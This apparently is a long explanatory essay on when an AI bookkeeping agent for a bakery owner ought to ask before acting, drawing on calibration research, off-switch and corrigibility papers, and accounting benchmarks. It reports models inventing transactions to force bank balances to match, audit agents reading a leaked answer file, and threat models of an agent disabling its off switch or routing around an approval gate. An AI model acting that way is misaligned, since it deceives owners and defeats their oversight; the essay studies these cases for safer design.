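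If the ranking is sound, the confidence figures can be corrected. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, did this by comparing models' stated confidence with their results on a separate set of questions and adjusting later estimates to match. If an agent has been right 82% of the time when it said "98%", the software can treat its 98% as 82%, which would make the agent ask about the refund. This works less well for a model that is equally confident about everything. In Sánchez's easier condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more, which leaves little to distinguish a doubtful refund from an obvious one.

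Wu and colleagues also show why average calibration is a poor guide to safety. Their score subtracts about 0.8 points for a wrong answer given with 80% confidence and 3.6 points for one given with 99% confidence. Two models with the same average calibration gap can therefore score very differently if one of them is occasionally certain and wrong, and that is the model that could pay the thief from a bakery's account.

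How well an agent estimates its chance of success also depends on how it is asked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of their tasks. The best-calibrated estimates came from prompts that told the agent to look for bugs in the work. Asking "What could be wrong with this payment?" may likewise work better than asking "How sure are you?"

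### Costs the owner cannot name

To the bakery owner, a wrong refund may be better or worse than a $95 loss, because it could win her a loyal customer or set a precedent she regrets. If she can't state the cost, the agent may use its own, and asking the agent what that cost is doesn't help much. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the medical decisions of GPT-5 and other models to infer how heavily each weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a referral to someone else. The models were poor at describing these preferences and at adopting different ones on request.

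A better agent would notice when it lacks a cost. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on this. In one case, a model had to decide whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. The full version stated what unnecessary support would cost. The incomplete version said only that the support would take about 45 minutes, which isn't enough to determine that cost. With a plain prompt, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After fine-tuning, they did so in 85% to 99.7%.

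For five of the six models, the most accurate arrangement was to have one fine-tuned model check whether it had all the costs and pass complete cases to another, which did the calculation. Models trained to give short answers still chose against their own stated probability in 16% to 43% of cases when the costs came in a form that was absent from training, such as a bet or an insurance premium. This would matter in a shop, because owners describe their costs in many different ways ("I can't afford to lose him, he orders for the whole office"). The training also taught the models only to notice that a cost was missing, not to ask about it.

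The cost ratio is the number of needless questions worth one avoided mistake, so the agent can ask the owner, "How many times would you let me bother you for nothing to avoid one wrong refund?" If she says ten, the threshold for refunds is 1 − 1/10, or 0.90, and a wrong refund matters to her about as much as $40. Horvitz pointed out that a user who directly sets a threshold similarly implies a set of costs. The owner may answer carelessly, but the question is about something she has experienced.

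### What the rule leaves out

The experiment had only two possible predictions, and every mistake had the same cost. The refund request has at least three possible answers: pay, offer credit or decline. Offering credit to someone the owner would have refunded is a small mistake, but turning away a regular customer may cost her far more than $95. The agent would need a separate cost for each kind of error, which makes the owner's part even harder.

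Most of the tasks also had little to do with one person's wishes. A hotel cancellation is an event, and a toxicity label reflects the opinions of many people. Only the film task was about a particular person's preferences, and the model had five of the viewer's earlier ratings to go on. An agent in its first week at the bakery may have no comparable record of the owner's preferences.

The rule treats each decision separately, so it undervalues questions whose answers the agent can reuse. If the owner's reply would settle the next nine late refunds as well as this one, a wrong guess puts $950 at risk instead of $95. The threshold then rises from 0.958 to 0.996, so the agent should ask even if it is fairly sure.

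The cost of asking also varies. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, so the best threshold for asking depends on how many requests the agent has already sent. A $4 question may be worth asking at the start of the day but not when it is twentieth in the queue.

Finally, the rule assumes that the owner's answer is always right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more general version that adds the expected cost of the person's mistakes to the cost of asking. If the owner is right with probability q, the threshold becomes q − c_l/c_w. For an owner who judges new bank details correctly 90% of the time, the invoice threshold falls from 0.998 to 0.898, so an agent that is 95% sure would do better to pay than to rely on her answer. Having someone phone the mill would be better still.

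## The off-switch game: asking an owner who knows less than the agent

An owner's answer may be wrong, and the agent may know things that she doesn't. A model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) helps to work out how useful her answer is in that case. The paper studies when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. But if the machine is unsure what the person wants, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person's decision to press it is evidence of what they want. The same mathematics applies to an agent that proposes a refund and waits for a yes or no.

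### Why a perfect owner is always worth asking

Let U be an action's value to the owner, positive or negative. The agent wants what is best for her but doesn't know U. It can act, which yields U, or do nothing, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and let her decide.

Acting yields E[U], the average of U over everything the agent considers possible, weighted by probability. Without asking, the agent can therefore expect the larger of E[U] and 0, written max(E[U], 0).

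Now suppose the owner always chooses well. She approves the action when U is positive and refuses it when U is negative, so asking yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average must then be at least E[U] and at least 0, which gives:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If asking takes no time or effort, asking an owner who always decides correctly is never worse than the agent's own best choice. Asking is strictly better whenever the agent gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, even if it is 99% sure of the good one.

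The proof holds only if her answer depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if she answers at random, asking is never better than the agent's own best choice. The same is true if she taps yes on everything, because the agent gets the result it would have got by acting without asking, and she loses the time it took to answer.

### What a fallible answer is worth

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the $95 refund is a good idea. If it is, the customer keeps coming back and the bakery owner gains $60 after the cost of the refund. Otherwise she loses the full $95. If the agent pays without asking, her expected gain is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 95, or $13.50. An owner with perfect judgment would approve only the good refunds, so asking her raises the expected gain to 0.7 × 60, or $42. Interrupting her costs $4, which leaves $38.

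A real owner makes mistakes. Let e be the probability that she gives the wrong answer, whichever answer is right. Asking her and obeying then yields:

0.7 × (1 − e) × 60 − 0.3 × e × 95 − 4 = 42 − 70.5e − 4

This is more than $13.50 as long as e is below about 0.35, so the agent should ask about this refund even if she gets one in three such questions wrong.

If the agent is already fairly sure, the owner has to be much more reliable for asking to be worthwhile. When the agent is 90% sure that the refund is a good idea, asking is better only if her error rate e is below about 9%. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel and believes that the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfect user is worth 40.5.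 Because the possible gain is so small, the assistant does better to book without asking if the user's error rate is above about 1.2%, even though asking carries no penalty.

An owner may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses separate error rates for good and bad actions. If the bakery owner refuses a good refund with probability r and approves a bad one with probability a, asking yields 42(1 − r) − 28.5a − 4. For an owner who approves everything, r is 0 and a is 1, so asking yields $9.50.

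It also matters why the owner makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) similarly describes someone who chooses almost at random between options of nearly equal value. Both models suit the refund, since an owner who barely prefers paying to refusing loses little by choosing wrongly. They don't suit the flour invoice, where she could make a $1,840 mistake because she can't tell a thief's account number from a legitimate one.

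Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The child can't judge when to stop the car, so it would be irresponsible to show them a big red off switch.

### Obeying an answer or weighing it

The calculation so far assumes that the agent does whatever the owner says. The agent could instead treat her answer as evidence, combine it with its existing beliefs, and then choose.

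Suppose she refuses the refund. The chance that she wrongly refused a good one adds 42e to the expected value of paying anyway, where e is her error rate, and the chance that she rightly refused a bad one subtracts 28.5(1 − e). Paying anyway looks better only if e is above about 0.40. Below that level, the agent that weighs her answer makes the same choice as the agent that obeys it. Between 0.40 and 0.50, the agent that weighs her answer pays the refund whether she approves or refuses it.

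| Owner's error rate | Pay without asking | Ask and obey | Ask and weigh the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $13.50 | $38.00 | $38.00 |
| 10% | $13.50 | $30.95 | $30.95 |
| 30% | $13.50 | $16.85 | $16.85 |
| 40% | $13.50 | $9.80 | $9.80 |
| 50% | $13.50 | $2.75 | $9.50 |

At 50% accuracy, her answer is no better than a coin toss. Obeying it costs $10.75 compared with paying without asking, while weighing it as evidence costs the $4 interruption. An agent that weighs answers correctly never loses more than $4 on average by asking, however unreliable the answers are.

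Neth attributes the difference to the agent's promise to obey, which removes its option of going ahead after the owner says no. Losing that option can make the agent worse off on average, even though gaining information alone can't.

Neth points out that even the claim about information holds only if the agent is certain to revise its beliefs correctly when it hears the answer. An agent that might read "fine, whatever" as enthusiastic approval doesn't meet that condition.

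Weighing an owner's answers as evidence, instead of simply obeying them, becomes more valuable as answers accumulate. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person values, then does whatever best fits that estimate. They proved that if the person sometimes errs and the robot's model of her is correct, the best version of the estimating robot does better overall than the obedient one.

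In their simulations, the estimating robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. People who made more mistakes eventually gained more from such a robot, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted. At the bakery, an agent that has seen the owner forgive nineteen late customers might correctly treat her hurried no to the twentieth as a mistake.

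### When only the agent has seen the evidence

In the original game, the owner knows U. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and let each side see something the other doesn't. In their main example, an agent has code that will delete some files for a user. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the agent knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

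| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks and can't describe the code, the user has to decide knowing only which operating system she has. Running unknown code has an average payoff of −1 on the old system, so she refuses, and +2 on the new one, so she approves. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

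When the agent asks about old-system code, the owner refuses it on the computer where it would work and approves it on the one where it would fail. She is perfectly rational, but she gets both wrong because she can't see the code. The agent does better by running old-system code without asking and asking only about new-system code, which raises the average payoff to 7/4.

The agent would do even better if it could tell her which code it had, because she would then approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can pass on everything it has seen, it can always leave the decision to her without losing anything.

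Suppose the bakery's agent finds that the customer first asked for the refund before the deadline, in an email sent to a mailbox the owner never opens. If the approval screen shows only a name, an amount and "two days late", the owner may refuse a refund she would have wanted to pay. The agent can help prevent this by adding one sentence: "The customer first wrote on the 3rd, before the deadline, but the message went to the old address."

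A little more communication can also make an agent ask less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent sees one of three situations, two of which can be rare. If it can't attach any message to its question, its best plan is to ask every time, for an average payoff of 7.5. If it can attach one of two labels, it can use them to distinguish the two rare situations and act alone in the common one, which raises the average to 9.75. If each rare situation occurs 5% of the time, the agent goes from always asking to asking one time in ten. With three labels it can describe every situation, so it can ask every time again and reach 10.25. (With their exact payoffs, another plan for two labels always asks and also reaches 9.75, but a slightly higher payoff for one outcome breaks the tie.)

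The labels make some questions much more useful, but not all of them, so the agent asks only about the cases it can explain. A phone notification that fits only a few words could have a similar effect. For a consequential payment, the product should give the agent enough room to state all the relevant evidence.

### When the agent's model of her is wrong

The case for weighing the owner's answers depends on the agent's probabilities being right. Suppose the true probability that a late refund is a good idea is still 70%, but the agent believes it is 95%. The owner is wrong 20% of the time, and the agent knows this. When she refuses, the agent calculates that the refund is still 83% likely to be a good idea, so it pays. The true probability after her refusal is 37%, and each refund paid over her refusal loses $38 on average.

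This agent pays no matter what she answers, so asking her yields only $9.50 per request, whereas obeying her would have yielded $23.90. The agent would also have no reason to change, because by its own figures the mistakes are hers. This error is realistic, since tests have often found language models to be overconfident.

The agent's model can also leave out something the owner cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed relevant features from a robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still did better than the robot that followed every order. A bakery agent that considers only the amount, the delay and the customer's past orders might treat the owner's refusal as a mistake when she refused because the customer had been rude to her staff.

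"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proposes a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how well its model accounts for each one. If the model often fails to account for them, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

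Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes a stronger case for obedience. People need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong, so the switch shouldn't depend on the agent's model being right. In one of his games, there is a 10% chance that the agent's goal contains a programming error. In half of those cases, the agent ignores an order to shut down and causes a disastrous loss of 50. This lowers the average outcome by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person can't expect to gain by using the agent.

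Carey then makes the agent obey the shutdown order automatically. The person can now order a safe action followed by a shutdown, which yields 1 if the agent works properly and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can find a way around the point where the order takes effect, the expected loss returns. Similarly, an approval gate in the bakery's accounting software gives little protection if the agent can also pay from a card saved in the browser.

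Other researchers also doubt that uncertainty is enough to make an agent defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents usually treat their goals as settled, which would remove their incentive to ask. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a separate objective that ranks above the task, so deference doesn't depend on the agent being unsure what the person wants.

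An agent that always obeys the owner will accept her mistaken refusals, which loses her some good refunds, each worth $60 in the illustration. But a mistaken refusal is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken payment. She may also care about making the decision herself, which the dollar figures don't include. Garber and colleagues similarly warn that a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants.

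The agent should therefore treat the owner's no as final, though it may point out once that she approved nineteen similar requests. It should treat her yes as permission, but also as evidence to weigh. If she approves a payment and the agent has a specific reason to think she lacked an important fact, it should hold the payment and tell her.

### Asking something she can answer

The error rate e depends on the question as well as on the person answering it. An owner may almost always be right about whether she wants to keep a customer but do no better than chance on a question about a bank account. The agent can therefore lower e by asking a question she is better able to answer.

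Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, suggest asking people only about short, simple actions, because people make more mistakes about long plans. A commenter on the essay objects that even a small action, such as sending a single bit over the internet, can be impossible to judge. Similarly, an owner may be unable to judge a request as short as "Pay the account ending in 4471?"

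They also suggest a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but lets the agent suggest something else. If the only choices are to approve the action or shut the agent off, a person who dislikes one proposal can't ask for another. In the refund example, the option of store credit serves the same purpose as "wait".

Invented figures can illustrate how much a call to the mill about the flour invoice is worth. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the new account is genuine. Paying a genuine invoice now is worth $40 to the owner, because deliveries continue without a dispute, and paying a thief loses her $1,840. Paying without asking yields 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 1,840, or −$148, on average, while holding the payment yields $0.

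| What the agent asks | How she answers | Cost of her time | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approve $1,840 to the flour mill?" | Always yes, because she ordered flour | $4 | −$152.00 |
| "Is this new account number right?" | Guesses, and is wrong half the time | $4 | −$78.00 |
| "Please call the mill on the old number. Did they change banks?" | Wrong 1% of the time | $12 | $21.80 |

The 1% and the $12 are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. A $12 call is better than holding the payment as long as it gives the wrong answer less than about 11% of the time. If the agent obeys the answer, asking either of the other two questions is worse than holding the payment without asking.

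## Bookkeeping agents: the price of a missed error and of a needless flag

A bookkeeping agent often faces doubts like the one about the $62 hardware charge. It can post its best guess or flag the item for a person to check. Researchers have tested agents on this kind of work since 2025, and one recent study puts a price on both missed errors and needless flags.

### Closing a company's books, month by month

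AccountingBench, which the research team Penrose published in 2025, tested models on closing the books of a real software company. Closing the books means recording and categorizing a month's transactions, then checking the totals against outside records such as bank statements. The models could search the company's data and write programs, and they had eight months of earlier entries to learn from. Each month started from the balances the model had left the month before.

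After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those a certified accountant had calculated, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). The gap later grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Penrose charted only the most accurate of each model's three runs, so a typical run was probably worse.

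The models kept passing the bank checks even after the books had gone wrong. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, Penrose explains that the models invented transactions, or pulled in unrelated ones, until the numbers matched. The instructions explicitly forbade this. Penrose team members say the ban helped at first, but the models eventually stopped following it.

Suppose the bakery's bank balance is $62 lower than its books because the agent never recorded the hardware charge. If the agent invents a $62 repair bill, the two figures agree and the owner has no reason to look further. Human bookkeepers sometimes do this too, and call the invented entry a plug. An honest agent would report that $62 is missing and that it doesn't know why.

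Errors also made later errors more likely. In one case, a model's opening bank balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. When models faced discrepancies like this, they tended to do nothing or to make a first pass without removing duplicates, which left the next month's books worse.

In a case from the same discussion, Claude had filed a web-hosting bill as a software subscription, although the company treated hosting as a direct cost of its service. One reader objected that an outside accountant wouldn't know this either and would ask what the supplier did. The Penrose team replied that the company's earlier entries showed the answer. An agent should therefore search those entries first and ask only if they don't answer the question.

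### Better models, and doubts they still don't raise

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 month-end tasks at ten fictional companies. Accounting experts wrote about 14 yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a language model graded the answers against them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right all eight times. The researchers had picked companies whose tasks were hard for earlier models, so an agent should do better on a bakery's routine entries.

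The top three models usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. Fable 5 released a restricted $15,000 balance because it mistook a program director's report for the donor's written authorization. The model read the report correctly but lacked the authority to act on it. It should have held the money and asked for the donor's letter.

Another common failure resembles the forced balances in Penrose's test. A fictional law firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense instead of in an account for costs advanced to clients. Muse Spark 1.1 compared two records of that account, found zero in both, and concluded that they agreed, but both should have included the fees. It recommended correcting $2,950 of wrongly labelled items and missed the $23,500.

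Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes models that identify a discrepancy early on, then omit or contradict it in the final entry. Of the 74 failures that Benchek and colleagues classified, seven fell into the broader category of a model losing a correct intermediate result. An owner who sees only the finished entry can't tell that the agent found a problem. The product could keep a separate list of open questions that the agent must clear before it closes the month.

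These scores don't measure how well agents judge when to ask a question instead of proceeding on an assumption. The researchers left out every task that needed a person's input, and they acknowledge that this removed a skill staff accountants use constantly.

The $62 amount is certain, but its category is in doubt. In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026) found that models got amounts right far more often than categories. They asked 12 models to reproduce 118 entries that seven organizations had made for cryptocurrency transactions. In the best of each model's three attempts, the amounts matched 97.8% of the time, but the model chose the right main account only 56.3% of the time. The models often picked a generic account when the organization had used a more specific one.

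Those organizations had hundreds of accounts to choose from, far more than a bakery needs. For ordinary small businesses, Public Accountant reports a 2025 test by the accounting software company Digits, in which none of 19 general-purpose models correctly classified more than 70% of 17,792 transactions. Digits sells a competing system, and newer models may do better. But an agent with 70% accuracy would fall below the 75% threshold for the hardware charge, so it should not just post its guess.

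### Pricing an audit in fines and wasted hours

A percentage score treats a missed $40,000 error and a missed $400 error alike. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, replaced it with money. Their test, called malha, generates a full tax year for an invented Brazilian company, including its invoices, ledger and tax filings. It then plants defects such as duplicate entries or private spending recorded as a business cost. An agent audits the result and reports what it finds. Its loss, in Brazilian reais (R$), is:

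loss = expected cost of the missed defects + R$250 × number of false findings

The R$250 stands for the professional time that someone spends chasing a problem that doesn't exist. The cost of a missed defect follows Brazilian tax law and depends on the kind of defect:

- A defect in how the company presents its filing costs 0.5% of annual revenue.
- A wrong record costs 5% of its value, up to 1% of annual revenue.
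- A defect of substance, such as claiming a tax credit on goods that don't qualify, costs its value plus a 75% fine, multiplied by the probability that the tax authority acts on it.

The main results assume a probability of 15%. Missing a R$1,000 defect of substance therefore costs 0.15 × 1.75 × 1,000, or R$262.50, only slightly more than the cost of one false finding.

Let q be the probability that a suspected defect is real. For the R$1,000 item, staying silent costs an average of q × R$262.50, and flagging it costs an average of (1 − q) × R$250, because a correct flag is free. The agent should therefore flag the item when q is above 49%. The threshold falls to 9% for a R$10,000 item and rises to 90% for a R$100 item. The escalation threshold described earlier works in a similar way, except that the owner pays $4 for every question, including the useful ones.

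In the first study, each of 30 companies had two planted defects. The study compared fixed rules (an ordinary program that runs the same checks every time) with two AI agents and two deliberately crude strategies.

| Approach | Average loss per audit |
|---|---|
| File as is, with no findings | R$24,360 |
| Flag everything | R$28,110 |
| Fixed rules | R$9,140 |
| Agent using gemini-hydrogen | R$12,331 |
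| Agent using deepseek-v4-pro | R$13,955 |

Flagging everything was worse than doing nothing. This strategy reported all 15 kinds of defect without citing any records, and the scoring gives no credit for a finding that doesn't identify the faulty record. It caught nothing and added R$3,750 to the loss, R$250 for each of the 15 reports. A bakery's agent would be similarly unhelpful if it wrote "Some of your expenses may be personal" without saying which ones.

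The rules caught the mechanical defect, such as a duplicate or an unbalanced entry, in 28 of the 30 companies. They could not catch the four kinds of defect that require judgment, including private spending. The gemini-hydrogen agent found about 58% of both groups and raised no false alarms, but it lost more money by missing mechanical defects than by missing those that require judgment. Both agents could run the rules as a tool, but in roughly four out of ten attempts they used up their 60 tool calls without reporting anything.

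Both agents could also open a file that leaked information about the kinds of defect in each company, and in most of the runs that the researchers checked, the agent had read it. The agents' figures are therefore a poor guide to what they could do unaided. When the researchers later ran another model on a different set of companies, its average loss was R$23,987 with the file available and R$35,155 without it.

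The ranking also depends on how likely the authority is to act. At a probability of 5%, the rules beat gemini-hydrogen by about R$5,100 per audit. At 40%, gemini-hydrogen was about R$3,300 ahead, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Nine catches and 123 false alarms

Theodoro and Theodoro tested running the rules first and letting an agent add whatever they missed. The test covered 60 new companies with poorly scanned documents, and used a stronger set of rules and an agent that could view the scans. The agent added 9 true findings and 123 false ones.

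On average, this hybrid still lost R$679 less per company than the rules alone. It cost less than the rules for 9 companies, more for 45 and the same for 6. The average saving came from catching a few large errors, which outweighed the small costs of many needless flags.

The nine catches avoided about R$71,500 in expected costs, or about R$581 for each of the 123 false findings. If a false finding costs less than this break-even price, the agent is worth having on average. At the higher price considered, R$1,500 per false finding, the hybrid lost R$1,883 more per company than the rules.

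An agent's usefulness can depend on who reviews its findings. An accountant who already has the ledger open may dismiss a false finding in minutes. An owner who doesn't understand the finding may have to call her accountant, which takes up her own time and adds the accountant's fee.

The count of 123 false findings may overstate the problem. The agent's instructions said that a rejected finding costs nothing, so it had little reason to hold back. An agent that knew the cost of a false alarm might raise fewer. The researchers also didn't check the false findings by hand. They tested only one inexpensive model, once per company, and the R$679 advantage is small enough to be due to chance.

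Fixed rules did well because they check every record and never run out of steps. The cheapest approach on these companies used the AI model only to transcribe the scanned pages, then applied the rules to the text. Its average loss was R$682, compared with R$3,835 for the hybrid, and it never cost more than the hybrid.

That result overstates how well the rules work, because they used the same keyword list as the program that planted the defects. When the researchers changed the wording or date format of four kinds of defect, the rules found none of the 60 examples. A text-reading agent found 35, but 15 of those differed only in date format, and one more rule would catch them. The agent found two of the 15 reworded private expenses.

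That last figure is discouraging for the bakery, since the $62 might be a private purchase. Rules can look for duplicates and missing receipts, and an agent can read the receipt, but "paint, brushes, 2 hooks" doesn't show whether the owner was redecorating the shop or her kitchen, so someone has to ask her.

### Post it, park it or ask now

The agent can put the charge in a holding account, which bookkeepers call a suspense account, and ask about it at a weekly review. Bookkeeping records each transaction in at least two accounts. The agent is certain that $62 left the bank, so it records that half normally and puts the other half in the holding account. The bank balance matches, and the open question stays visible. Inventing a repair bill would also make the balance match, but it would hide the question.

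Suppose, as before, that a wrong category costs $16 to correct later and that interrupting the owner costs $4. Suppose also that a weekly review costs her $4 to sit down to and 50 cents for each item. With eight items on the list, that comes to $1 each. The expected costs for the hardware charge are then:

| Agent's confidence in its guess | Post the guess | Ask now | Park for the weekly review |
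|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | $0.32 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| 80% | $3.20 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| 50% | $8.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 |

Because each question now costs less, the agent should ask more often, posting its guess only when it is at least 94% sure instead of 75%. It should ask immediately only if waiting a week would cost more than $3.

A weekly review can also make an imprecise agent's flags worth checking. The hybrid in malha raised nearly 14 false alarms for each real error it caught. If the bakery's agent did the same and interrupted the owner each time, 15 questions would cost her $60 to prevent one $16 mistake. On a single weekly list, they would cost $11.50. This saving disappears if she stops reading after the fifth item, so the agent should still leave out the entries least likely to be wrong.

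The agent can shorten the list by grouping similar items. Three charges from the same hardware shop need only one question, and the answer may become a standing rule. That rule should depend on which card the owner used. Public Accountant notes that purchases from the same merchant can belong in different categories depending on the account used to pay.

Some parked questions should go to her accountant instead. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* describes a study of AI-assisted bookkeeping at 79 small and midsize firms. Productivity and report quality improved, but someone still needed the expertise to evaluate the software's work. The bakery owner can say what she bought, but the accountant should decide whether shelving counts as a repair or as equipment.

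### When waiting starts to cost money

Delay does little harm in bookkeeping because the money has already moved. The $62 is gone whichever category the agent chooses, and the category doesn't matter until someone uses the books to prepare a report, a loan application or a tax return. Until then, changing it takes a few seconds. Delaying a payment or a customer's refund request does more harm because a supplier or customer is waiting.

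Posting a wrong guess can cause trouble sooner than parking the charge would. Penrose's models did well in the first month partly because they copied the treatment of similar past transactions. If the bakery's agent files the $62 as a repair, it may copy that entry for the next hardware charge, and the owner will eventually have several entries to correct.

Setting a charge aside to ask about later has its own risks. The owner will probably remember a trip to the hardware shop for a week, but perhaps not for three months. A charge she doesn't recognize may be fraud, and the agent should ask about it right away so that she can dispute it with her bank.

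Waiting to ask about a possible error can create more work once the accounting period closes. According to Stripe's *Corrections*, the company's revenue software lists changes to a closed period in a separate corrections report. What would have been a simple edit becomes an adjustment that someone may have to explain. The agent should therefore schedule the review before the monthly close, even if that means asking a few days early.

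An item parked in a holding account can become an error if it is still there at year-end. Theodoro and Theodoro planted defects of this kind, with money left in a temporary account in December. In one of their tests, an agent caught only 3 of 9 such cases, while a simple rule caught them all. The bakery's software should use a similar rule to list everything still in the holding account in early December, rather than rely on the agent to check.

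A tax deadline can make a wrong guess more expensive. Suppose the return is due tomorrow and amending it later would cost $100 instead of $16. If the agent is 80% sure, posting its guess now has an expected cost of $20, so a $4 question is worthwhile. The agent should ask unless it is at least 96% sure, and it can't wait for a review that falls after the deadline. If the owner doesn't reply in time, leaving the $62 out of her deductions may cost her a little extra tax, but it avoids claiming a private purchase as a business expense.

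## Where to place check-ins in a long task

Closing the bakery's books takes several steps, and most of them build on earlier ones. If the agent matches a bill to the wrong delivery, the payment list it drafts will be wrong too. Checking the work after every step takes up the owner's time, but if she checks only at the end, one early mistake may mean redoing most of the job. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate which check-ins save the most time.

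### How people trace an agent's mistake

The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents on five jobs, such as filling an online cart with pizza ingredients or copying invoices into a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants checked every step of the first job, but for the other four they checked only the final result and explained aloud how they looked for errors.

Most of them first checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they read through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid that step and everything after it.

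Seven of the eight participants disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. One agent let people take over at any time, but six participants said they still didn't know when to look. Checking everything was no better, and one participant would rather have done the job without the agent.

### Calculating the expected time

Suppose the owner knows that everything up to step i is right, and she will next check after step j. Let V(j) be the shortest expected time needed to finish the job once step j is known to be right. Her expected time from step i is:

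T(i, j) = confirm + P × V(j) + sum of F(m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The parts of the formula are:

- "Confirm" is the time she needs to judge the result after step j. She spends it whether or not the result is right.
- P is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j succeeded, which is the product of their success rates. In that case she carries on from step j.
- F(m) is the probability that step m is the first to fail. The sum covers every step from i + 1 to j.
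- If step m failed first, she inspects each step from i + 1 to m, explains the mistake, and waits while the agent repeats steps m to j. She then carries on from step m − 1, the last one she knows is right.

The formula leaves out the time the agent takes to do each step the first time, because that is the same under every schedule. The comparison between schedules also leaves out correction time, because the owner has to explain each mistake no matter when she finds it.

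The calculation works backward from the end of the job, where V is zero because no work remains. One step earlier, only one schedule is possible. Two steps earlier, there are two, and the calculation keeps the faster one. When it reaches the start, it has found the best place for the next check from every point in the job.

### A five-step example

In the researchers' example, the five steps have success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. At the bakery, the steps could be sorting the month's transactions, matching bills to deliveries, comparing the books with the bank statement, drafting the payment list and sending the payments.

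Once step 4 is known to be right, the agent runs step 5 and the owner checks it, which takes one unit. If step 5 failed, which has a 15% chance, she spends one unit inspecting it and one waiting for the agent to redo it, and is then back where she started. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives 1.53.

The table shows the expected time for each possible next check, assuming she keeps the same check if the agent has to start again from the same point.

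| Last step known to be right | Check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.77 | **7.51** | 8.00 | 8.81 | 9.49 |
| Step 1 | – | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.90 | 6.14 |
| Step 2 | – | – | 3.72 | 3.55 | **3.22** |
| Step 3 | – | – | – | 3.06 | **2.39** |
| Step 4 | – | – | – | – | **1.53** |

The fastest plan is for the owner to check the work after steps 2 and 5. The first two steps are the least reliable, and there is only a 49% chance that both succeed. If she waited until the end, the agent would have to redo the last three steps more than half the time because of a mistake in the first two. Once those two are right, there is a 65% chance that the other three all succeed, so one check at the end is enough. If she finds at the first check that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, her next check moves to after step 3.

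Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated 16-step job where the middle four steps had a success rate of only 75%. The fastest schedule placed checks closer together around those four steps.

Evenly spaced check-ins can be better if all steps are equally reliable and the aim is to find out which one went wrong. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) simulates a 20-step process in which evidence of a mistake fades with each later step. Checks after steps 5, 10 and 15 reduced the worst-case error in tracing a fault by 40% to 47% compared with schedules that put the checks early, late or at random. An owner who mainly wants to finish sooner has more reason to concentrate check-ins on the weak steps.

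### The test with 48 people

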